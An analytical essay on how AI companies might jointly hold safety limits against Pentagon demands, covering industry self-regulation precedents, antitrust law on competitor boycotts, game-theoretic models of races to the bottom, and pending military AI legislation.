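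Research that followed chemical plants until 2001 and tried to correct for which firms chose to join Responsible Care estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. These results apply to the programme's original version. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders verified, according to its reply to critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

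Lenox also explained why a weak programme can survive. A few big companies, such as Dow and DuPont, had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they stayed even while others did little. Anthropic might do the same in a body that defended safety limits. But Dow could improve its own factories whatever its competitors did, whereas Anthropic can't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model.

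### Why the nuclear industry did better

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, takes its title from that shared danger.

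INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and can take good ideas home. INPO grades each plant in confidence, but the industry's chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. A chief executive who could ignore a trade association's report may find it harder to face peers who know that his plant is among the worst.

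Peer pressure alone was not always enough. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant but had not got the changes it wanted. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner's board a letter blaming senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

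INPO's criticism carried more weight because the regulator could act on it. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored INPO therefore risked losing the income from its reactor. The companies' jointly owned insurer added financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it set premiums.

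Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the regulator, which tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also supervised only a small number of companies, and regulation limited competition between them. An electricity company in Pennsylvania gained few customers when one in California closed a reactor, so *g* was close to zero in the rule for one company's decision.

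AI companies have tried a small version of peer inspection. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Each company could learn about flaws that its own tests had missed. But neither could penalise the other, and testing a public model does not show what a military contract allows.

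Insurance might supply some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposed a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers, that would cover them for catastrophic accidents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects this to happen only if the government makes such insurance compulsory. Even then, an insurer would probably care more about an AI system causing a disaster than about lawful surveillance, which may never lead to a claim.

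### When the government wants fewer limits

The chemical and nuclear industries both faced a government that favoured higher standards. Chemical companies hoped that Responsible Care would save them from stricter laws, and nuclear companies knew that the regulator could close their plants. A company that left its industry body, or ignored the body's rules, could expect more trouble from the government.

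In 2026 the Pentagon reversed that incentive by rewarding companies that accepted the all-lawful-use clause and punishing the one that refused. If an industry body had expelled OpenAI for signing, the Pentagon would have had no reason to object, and OpenAI would have kept its contract. To deter OpenAI from signing, the body would have needed a penalty that outweighed both the contract and the risk of a designation. Other parts of the government, including Judge Lin's court, disagreed with the Pentagon, but although a court can protect a company that refuses, that doesn't make its competitors refuse too.

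According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. Campaign groups, large customers and foreign governments could still press AI companies to keep their limits. Each would have to matter to a company at least as much as the Pentagon does, and keep up the pressure for longer than the customer backlash against OpenAI lasted.

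Medieval merchant guilds could enforce embargoes because they had power over their members' sales. No AI industry body has that power, and antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

Government backing also gives a self-regulatory body an answer to the charge that private companies are making public policy. INPO helped enforce safety goals the regulator shared. A body that punished AI companies for selling lawful services to the military would be enforcing goals the elected government had rejected, which is close to the "veto power" Hegseth complained of.

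### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry already has a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists board members from those four companies and from Amazon and Meta. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy the most advanced models, show a record of attention to safety and intend to contribute to the Forum's work.

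The Forum publishes guidance, funds research and helps its members share information. It focuses on severe dangers, such as AI that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The report describes no inspections and no penalties for members that ignore the guidance. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, too little to pay for anything like INPO's inspections.

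The Forum does offer members one benefit they might not want to lose. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum could in theory withhold this information from a company that broke a shared limit, but the company would then be slower to fix dangerous flaws in its models, which would make the public less safe.

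The Forum appears to have taken no public position on Anthropic's designation. That is unsurprising given its board. Anthropic was one of the six companies on it, and by 1 May four of the other five had signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Military use of AI also falls largely outside the dangers the Forum was set up to study. xAI, the first company to accept the clause for classified systems, was not on the board, so even a Forum rule against signing would not have bound it.

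Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a stronger body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, so these standards would be easier to enforce than a limit on what the military does with a model.

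The companies modeled their body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine its members and expel them, and a firm that deals with the public generally can't stay in business without belonging. Federal law gives it that power, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The reports of their plan don't describe how the body would punish a member. If the law didn't require companies to belong, one facing an expensive penalty could leave.

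### The proposals to slow AI development

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have also proposed joint limits on how quickly AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

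Such a law would deal with free riding directly, because a company could not escape the rules by leaving a voluntary group. In September, Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that does not commit them to the details of the law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

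The law would also give the government a new way to pressure AI companies. An administration that wanted a company to drop its limits on military use could hold up the company's next training run and cite safety as the reason. The Pentagon dispute makes this a practical concern. Amodei's plan would therefore need firm criteria for blocking a training run and a way for companies to challenge a block quickly in court.

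On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones, so a lower score is better.

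The companies do not agree that perplexity is the right number to limit, though a number seems easier to check than a promise about surveillance. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay within a perplexity limit and still build the kind of system it was supposed to restrain by relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

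Neither proposal would have settled the dispute with the Pentagon, because both concern how companies develop AI rather than what governments may do with it. But they show that fierce competitors are willing to discuss common restraints in public. With these proposals, each company would want its rivals to slow down too, and no customer has offered any of them a contract for refusing to slow down.

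### The joint statement on cryptography

A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI took a common position while dealing with the US government. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked the two companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to a secret system of regulation. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed reports that it had requested a pause.

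In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

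If the NSA did ask for a pause, a joint reply helped both companies. If each had answered privately, either might have worried that it would stop while its competitor continued. Publishing one statement let each company know the other's position, which the employees' open letter had tried to do in February.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the companies and the administration as coordinating their statements to calm the public, and the White House promoted the companies' message, so it would be a mistake to read the statement as defiance. Three days earlier, eight technology companies had backed the NSA's call for a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios'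 *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). None of these statements required a company to give up a government contract or risk a designation.

The 5 December statement contains something close to a shared safety limit. Both companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The government appears to support this limit, but the companies announced no inspections and no penalty for weakening it. They also did not say whether it applies to intelligence agencies, which have their own reasons to break codes. If an agency asked for an exception, each company would again have to decide whether to refuse without knowing what the other would do.

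## What rivals may lawfully agree on, and whether they should

On 26 February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to stand together against the Pentagon's demands. If the two chief executives had agreed to do that, they might have broken American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The law gives competitors much more freedom to argue in court or lobby the government together. This is one reason support for Anthropic came as briefs and statements instead of a joint refusal to sell.

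The main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means a court will not consider the reasons for them. A joint refusal to sell can also be illegal per se.

### The lawyers who refused government work

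In 1983, Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. When they asked for a raise, the mayor was sympathetic but said the city had no money. The lawyers then agreed to take no new cases after 6 September unless the city raised their fees, and about 90% of them kept to the agreement. Within ten days, officials believed the criminal justice system was close to collapse. On 20 September, the city council raised the rate to $35.

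The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against the lawyers' association and won in the Supreme Court in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). All nine justices agreed that the boycott was illegal. They were willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that higher fees had given poor defendants better representation, but they held that a good cause does not excuse such an agreement. Six of them also held that the FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had enough market power to affect prices.

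A joint refusal by AI companies to work for the Pentagon resembles the lawyers' boycott. The lawyers sold a service to a government, withheld it together to get better terms and said they were protecting other people's rights. The Court warned that excusing every sincere boycott would let government contractors avoid antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations". An AI company that refuses surveillance work because it thinks existing law protects Americans too weakly has such a theory.

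### Lobbying and political boycotts

Competitors may lobby together under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965. In the 1961 case, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that merely trying to influence the passage or enforcement of laws does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the aim is to harm a competitor. Later rulings extended this protection to lawsuits, except for "sham" cases that have no realistic chance of success and serve only to burden a competitor.

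The Washington lawyers also wanted the government to act, but this doctrine did not protect their boycott, because they restrained competition themselves by refusing to work until the city paid more. In the railroads' case, any harm to the truckers would have come from the laws the railroads wanted.

The lawyers also relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi. But the residents were customers who demanded equal treatment and sought no commercial advantage, while the lawyers were competitors who wanted higher fees.

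AI companies that jointly refused an all-lawful-use clause would fall between the lawyers and the residents. They would be competitors withholding a product from a customer, but they would give up revenue to protect other people. These rulings don't settle whether a court would treat that as a commercial boycott or a political one.

The companies could point out that the lawyers never denied they were seeking an economic advantage. The government could reply that each AI company would have a financial reason to join, because the agreement would stop its competitors from taking the contracts it refused. An agreement can also count as price fixing without mentioning price. In 1980, for example, the Court applied the per se rule to beer wholesalers accused of agreeing to stop giving retailers credit.

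### Four ways to support a competitor

Filing one brief together is the safest option. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects the signers even if they expect to profit from the result, so the fifteen companies that jointly backed Apple in 2016 took little antitrust risk. But the doctrine does not protect everything rivals discuss while drafting, and a separate agreement on what each will tell the Pentagon could still be illegal. A joint letter asking the Pentagon to offer every supplier the same terms should also be protected, and equal terms would make it harder for the Pentagon to divide the suppliers.

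Companies may also publish the same safety limit independently, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement. If Anthropic announces a limit and Google decides by itself to adopt it, they have not agreed to anything. A court can still infer an agreement from further evidence, such as private meetings or a decision that would make no business sense unless competitors did the same. Saying "we will refuse" is therefore much safer than saying "we will refuse if OpenAI does", which sounds like an offer, although the conditional statement is more useful in a coordination game.

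Suppliers that exchanged contract terms could check government claims that their competitors had given in. The NSA reportedly told Qwest that the other large carriers had done so. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges, and are more suspicious when the information is recent and detailed and there are few competitors. A handful of AI companies privately sharing current prices while bidding for the same contract would face serious legal risk. Sharing only the wording of a surveillance clause would be less risky, though it could still help them agree to hold out for the same wording. Publishing the clause, as OpenAI did with parts of its Pentagon contract, is safer because it also informs the public. Secrecy rules may prevent companies from sharing or publishing the terms of classified contracts.

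An agreement that nobody will sign an all-lawful-use clause is the most dangerous option because it closely resembles the lawyers' boycott. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) identified a similar problem with agreements to pause AI development. Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also help prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. The companies would be refusing the same administration whose Justice Department could prosecute them. The federal government can also sue for three times its own losses as a customer.

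OpenAI and Google could each lawfully have refused on their own, so antitrust law does not explain why they signed. OpenAI also seems to have been willing to take some antitrust risk. In September 2026, Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption before working with competitors on slowing AI development.

### Exemptions for AI safety

That remark is now part of a lawsuit. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business), alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions worth less.

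The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. As Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat an essay by Amodei as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's statement that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If a court accepts that reasoning, executives will have to be more careful about publicly praising a competitor's safety limit, especially if they are also meeting that competitor in private. The case is weaker if the statements show only that several companies favoured a slowdown, because holding the same opinion is not an agreement to act on it.

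The companies have little official guidance. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. On 23 February 2026 they began asking for comments on a replacement, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. By August they had issued nothing on AI security, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted. A company can ask either agency for its view of a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, whereas Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

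Just Security also reported testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the companies accuse Chinese labs of using it to copy their models. The testimony suggests that antitrust fears can prevent cooperation that the government wants, although the Forum's members have an interest in looser rules.

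The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would provide some protection. It would let companies share information about certain AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the development or use of AI to reduce them. Companies planning a joint delay or limit would first have to notify the Justice Department. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

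The bill would probably not protect a joint refusal of the Pentagon's clause. It covers six kinds of risk, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but not mass surveillance by the US government. The six also include a serious loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. Companies might cite that risk to justify refusing an autonomous weapon that nobody could switch off, but it would be harder to apply to one that a commander could stop at any time. They would also have to warn the Justice Department before refusing the Pentagon.

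Senators also sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration has been hostile to the companies' own request for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, calling it "moat-digging", a charge that they want to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request "a ruse".

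Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, but it would not stop consumers or state governments from suing. The agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still passed a law the next year to protect companies that did so.

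### Who should decide what the military may do

Even if Congress let AI companies refuse the Pentagon together, doing so might be wrong. The main objection is that voters can't remove the head of an AI company, as they can a president or a member of Congress. The military can look for another supplier when one refuses a lawful use, but if every capable supplier agrees to refuse, the companies have in effect banned that use without any legislature's approval.

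The companies' defenders can answer that a company that sells to the government need not support everything the law permits. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress for new powers. On this view, the government is wrong to punish a company for refusing. Lin's ruling on retaliation similarly protected Anthropic from punishment but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

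This is a strong defence of one company's refusal, but a much weaker defence of a joint refusal, because it depends on the government being able to buy elsewhere, which a joint refusal is meant to prevent.

The difference is easier to see with a limit that Anthropic's supporters might dislike. Suppose only five companies make AI good enough to coordinate a city's defence against a large missile attack, and the missiles would arrive too quickly for a person to approve each interception. The companies agree not to supply this AI because they believe a machine should never fire without human approval.

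If one company refused, people who wanted the defence could disagree with it and still accept its right to refuse, since another company could do the work. But if all five agreed to refuse, a few company boards would have left the city with no defence. Anyone who thinks the government should be able to override that agreement cannot defend a joint ban on surveillance just by saying that sellers may choose their customers.

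The companies would need to explain why surveillance is different from missile defence. One good reason is that a government can use mass surveillance against its political opponents, which makes elections a less reliable check on that government. Missile defence does not threaten elections in the same way. But this argument depends on the limit being a good one, and the companies would still be judging that for everyone else.

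The missile example also weakens the government's case for punishing suppliers. If the Pentagon threatened to designate all five companies supply chain risks, one of them might give in, but carrying out the threat would exclude the only products that could defend the city. The government could instead offer more money, pay for a new supplier or try to compel production under the Defense Production Act, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic. Forcing unwilling engineers to build a complicated weapon might not work well, but unlike excluding the suppliers, it would be an attempt to get the weapon.

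It also matters which part of the elected government has decided. The demand for an all-lawful-use clause came from Hegseth's department, not from a vote in Congress on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. The companies could refuse together for 90 days to give Congress time to act. That would respect elected government more than a permanent refusal would, but the Washington lawyers' boycott was also temporary, and the city gave in because it could not wait. The federal government might also be unable to go 90 days without a missile defence.

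The companies would do better to lobby together for a law that sets the limit. Noerr-Pennington protects that lobbying, and obeying the law afterwards would not be a conspiracy. A law could also bind the Pentagon, which then could not get around the limit by finding a more willing supplier. If Congress rejected the proposal, each company could still refuse on its own.

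## Whether competition for contracts becomes a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards one after another, to a level most of them would not have chosen together. Competition for contracts becomes a race to the bottom on safety limits only if the limits loosened over time, competition between suppliers caused this, and the companies would have kept stricter limits if they could have decided together. It is not a race to the bottom if the companies wanted to drop their limits anyway, or if the government would have forced even a sole supplier to drop them.

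Askell and colleagues applied the idea to safety work in AI development. If one company cuts its testing to release a system sooner, its competitors have a reason to cut theirs too. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't seem to race this way. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker, which keeps the "bottom" at a level most people accept.

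### A model of the race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model of such a race. Two companies each need to complete W rounds of development. The faster company in each round gets a small benefit, b, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize, B. A safe company pays a cost, c, in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. An unsafe company also earns nothing in any round in which it is caught.

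The model has 100 companies, each of which is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. Companies tend to imitate those that earn more, so profitable strategies spread.

In a short race, the final prize is much larger than b and c, so the outcome depends almost entirely on s and p. In one of the paper's examples, unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of disaster. If, for simplicity, the prize is worth 100 for each round of a safe race, two safe companies share it and get 50 each. An unsafe company beats a safe one unless disaster strikes, and it finishes sooner, so it averages 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. Two unsafe companies average 30 each.

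| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its opponent does, but both would earn more if both were safe.

More generally, two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if it does better than unsafe behaviour against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads although safe behaviour would leave the companies better off.

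A rule requiring safety helps only when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, companies are careful without a rule. Below it, the rule delays a useful technology to prevent a danger that is small compared with the benefit of speed.

Trust between companies can help, but only near the top of the zone. When the chance of disaster is 70%, a company facing a safe opponent gets 50 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe, so it would stay safe if it trusted its opponent to do the same. But if its opponent is unsafe, it gets nothing by being safe and 22.5 by being unsafe. By the rule Askell and colleagues use for trust, a company should stay safe only if it is at least 82% sure that its opponent will. When the chance of disaster is 60%, no amount of trust is enough.

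Copying the opponent doesn't help much in a short race, since a company that starts safe is already behind when it responds. Both safe strategies do better in long races, where the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the model to include private inspectors, licensed by the government, that every AI company must use. A careless inspector catches nobody, and a thorough one spends 1 more. Suppose companies can see which kind they face and behave safely only under a thorough one. If the government pays inspectors only for the violations they find, a thorough inspector finds none and loses 1, while a careless one breaks even. Inspectors then stop making the effort, and companies go back to cutting corners.

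Bova and colleagues recommend paying every inspector unless the government later finds that they missed a violation. With a payment of 2, a thorough inspector earns 1, and a careless inspector who is caught earns nothing. This works only if the government has the skill to check the inspectors and wants them to find violations.

### When one customer writes the terms

In these models, companies gain by developing AI faster. Dropping a limit on surveillance doesn't speed up development, but a company gains from it because a customer wants the limit gone and will either pay for that or punish a supplier that refuses.

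The models also assume that an unsafe company may ruin itself, but the harm from mass surveillance falls mainly on the people being watched. If p is zero in the model by Han and colleagues, two unsafe companies always earn more than two safe ones, and the dilemma disappears. The public could still suffer, but the model measures social welfare by the companies' average earnings. Companies will want a limit on surveillance only if losing it hurts them in some other way, for example because employees resign or because the people in charge think the use is wrong.

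Suppose a company with no competitors is offered a government contract worth 10 to it, but accepting would do 12 worth of harm to its staff relations, its reputation and the causes its leaders care about. The company would refuse. If the government adds a penalty of 5 for refusing, the company accepts, because it would lose 2 by accepting and 5 by refusing. This is coercion rather than a race to the bottom, because the company has no competitors.

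Now suppose there is no penalty but a competitor is willing to sign, and 7 of the 12 comes from the use happening at all, whoever supplies the system. The company will suffer that 7 either way, so it compares the contract's 10 with the remaining 5 and accepts. Competition has removed a limit that the company would have kept on its own.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands while it was the only supplier of AI models for classified systems, and kept refusing after xAI signed. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic and found other suppliers, so Google had two reasons to give in: it could be punished too, and it could lose the work to a competitor. Google's contract isn't evidence of which reason mattered more.

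Looser limits might also be a good thing. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is bad for the companies in it and good for their customers. The Pentagon could say the same about competition that loosens restrictions on lawful military work. On that view, competition stopped a few suppliers from imposing conditions that no legislature had approved, and the "bottom" is what the law already allows. That is a reasonable answer if the law protects people well enough, but Amodei's main objection was that it doesn't protect them well enough from surveillance.

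### What companies promise in public

The companies loosened their published rules on military work before the dispute with the Pentagon began. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. During 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all opened their models to American defence customers.

Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, including the promises on weapons and surveillance it had made after the Project Maven protest. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, where they described a global competition for leadership in AI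 and argued that democracies should lead.

They were writing about competition between countries, but Google's main American rivals were by then selling to the military, so competition for contracts may have mattered too. The order of events is consistent with a race to the bottom. However, Google made the change 11 months before Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the all-lawful-use clause, so the clause cannot have caused it. Google's leaders may also have wanted more military work whatever their rivals did, in which case an agreement among the companies would not have kept the list in place.

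Public promises became somewhat stricter again in 2026. Anthropic kept its two limits, OpenAI published three of its own, and Google still says that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance. These statements are weak evidence of what the companies will refuse to do, because a company can publish a limit and then sign a contract that doesn't enforce it.

### What the contracts allow

Contract terms matter more, and they clearly became less restrictive. At the start of 2026, the Pentagon's only supplier of AI models for classified systems prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By May, the department had eight suppliers that accepted lawful operational use, and it was replacing the original supplier, which had not accepted those terms.

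This happened without Anthropic giving up either of its last two limits. A customer can get looser limits by changing suppliers, and a survey of each company's policy over time would not show that.

But the contracts did not become steadily looser. OpenAI's had more published limits than xAI's, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance wording within three days, after its employees and customers objected. Google then accepted weaker terms in April, when fewer people were paying attention. Competition seems to have weakened the terms, and public anger seems to have partly reversed that at OpenAI, where it was directed.

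Some evidence suggests that the companies would have kept stricter limits if they could have chosen together. Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and Google endorses a version of both. xAI probably would not have joined them, but a race to the bottom requires only that most of the companies would have preferred a higher standard. The main doubt is whether such statements are sincere, because an executive loses little by praising a limit that a competitor's contract has already made impossible to keep.

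### Safeguards and actual use

Outsiders cannot tell whether the technical safeguards on these models weakened, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published what its safeguards for government customers blocked before 2026 or block now. Some may even have become stronger in secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was working with AI companies on safety measures it had not made public.

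Slightly more is known about how the military uses the models. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave in June for a lawsuit against xAI. According to the declaration, a government version of Grok had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for targeting, which helped the military strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the war with Iran.

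More military use of AI does not by itself mean that a company has dropped a limit, and the military did not necessarily get this capability because xAI accepted looser terms. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while Anthropic's limits were in force. Neither report describes a weapon that attacked without human approval, or mass surveillance of Americans.

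How the military uses AI may also be changing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, said that planners who once asked AI how to strike a given target now also ask it to help decide what to attack and with which weapons. A human can still approve every strike, but 2,000 targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, and some approvals may have been hasty even if many officers shared the work. In that case the military could comply with a limit on fully autonomous weapons while losing much of the human judgment that the limit is meant to protect.

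The Pentagon has said more about how many people use AI than about what they use it for. Warren pointed out that when the department announced the May agreements, its evidence of success was that more than 1.3 million employees had used its AI platform in five months. She asked whether the department uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans or to choose which of them to put under surveillance. Detailed answers would show whether the military's use of AI is still within Anthropic's two limits.

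### Bills that would bind every supplier

A law that prohibited a particular use would remove the advantage of giving in. Even a contract with the all-lawful-use clause would exclude that use, since it would no longer be lawful. Companies have asked for this kind of rule before. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for facial recognition regulation that would require every company to invest in preventing misuse. Without such a rule, a company that builds in safeguards pays for them while its competitors don't.

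Several senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance, for lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, or to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions are close to Anthropic's limits. The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained human. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar domestic surveillance with AI and most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

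These ideas are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for most Pentagon activities. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) tracks the House and Senate versions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would ban the same three uses as Slotkin's bill but, according to Just Security, drops her waiver.

The committee's text on surveillance could meet much of Anthropic's objection. It would stop the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The word "profile" could close the loophole that Brad Carson described in OpenAI's contract, since picking out everyone who visits a certain mosque is hard to deny as profiling. But Arms Control Association's *U.S.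 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) found the text less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival bills from Democratic senators.

The weapons rules are looser than Anthropic's limit. They require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive that has never had a clear definition. The committee adds that an operator must be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system must record how it selected its targets. But a weapon that met these conditions could still choose and attack targets by itself, and the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Companies with stricter limits could therefore still lose contracts to companies that offered only what the law required.

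Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association points out that the administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version is less strict. It tells the Pentagon to update its weapons directive and extend it to AI that materially influences decisions about using force. It also requires a programme for reporting failures and weaknesses in AI systems. A supplier could not rely on an instruction to update the directive as it could on a ban, because the Pentagon would write the new policy itself.

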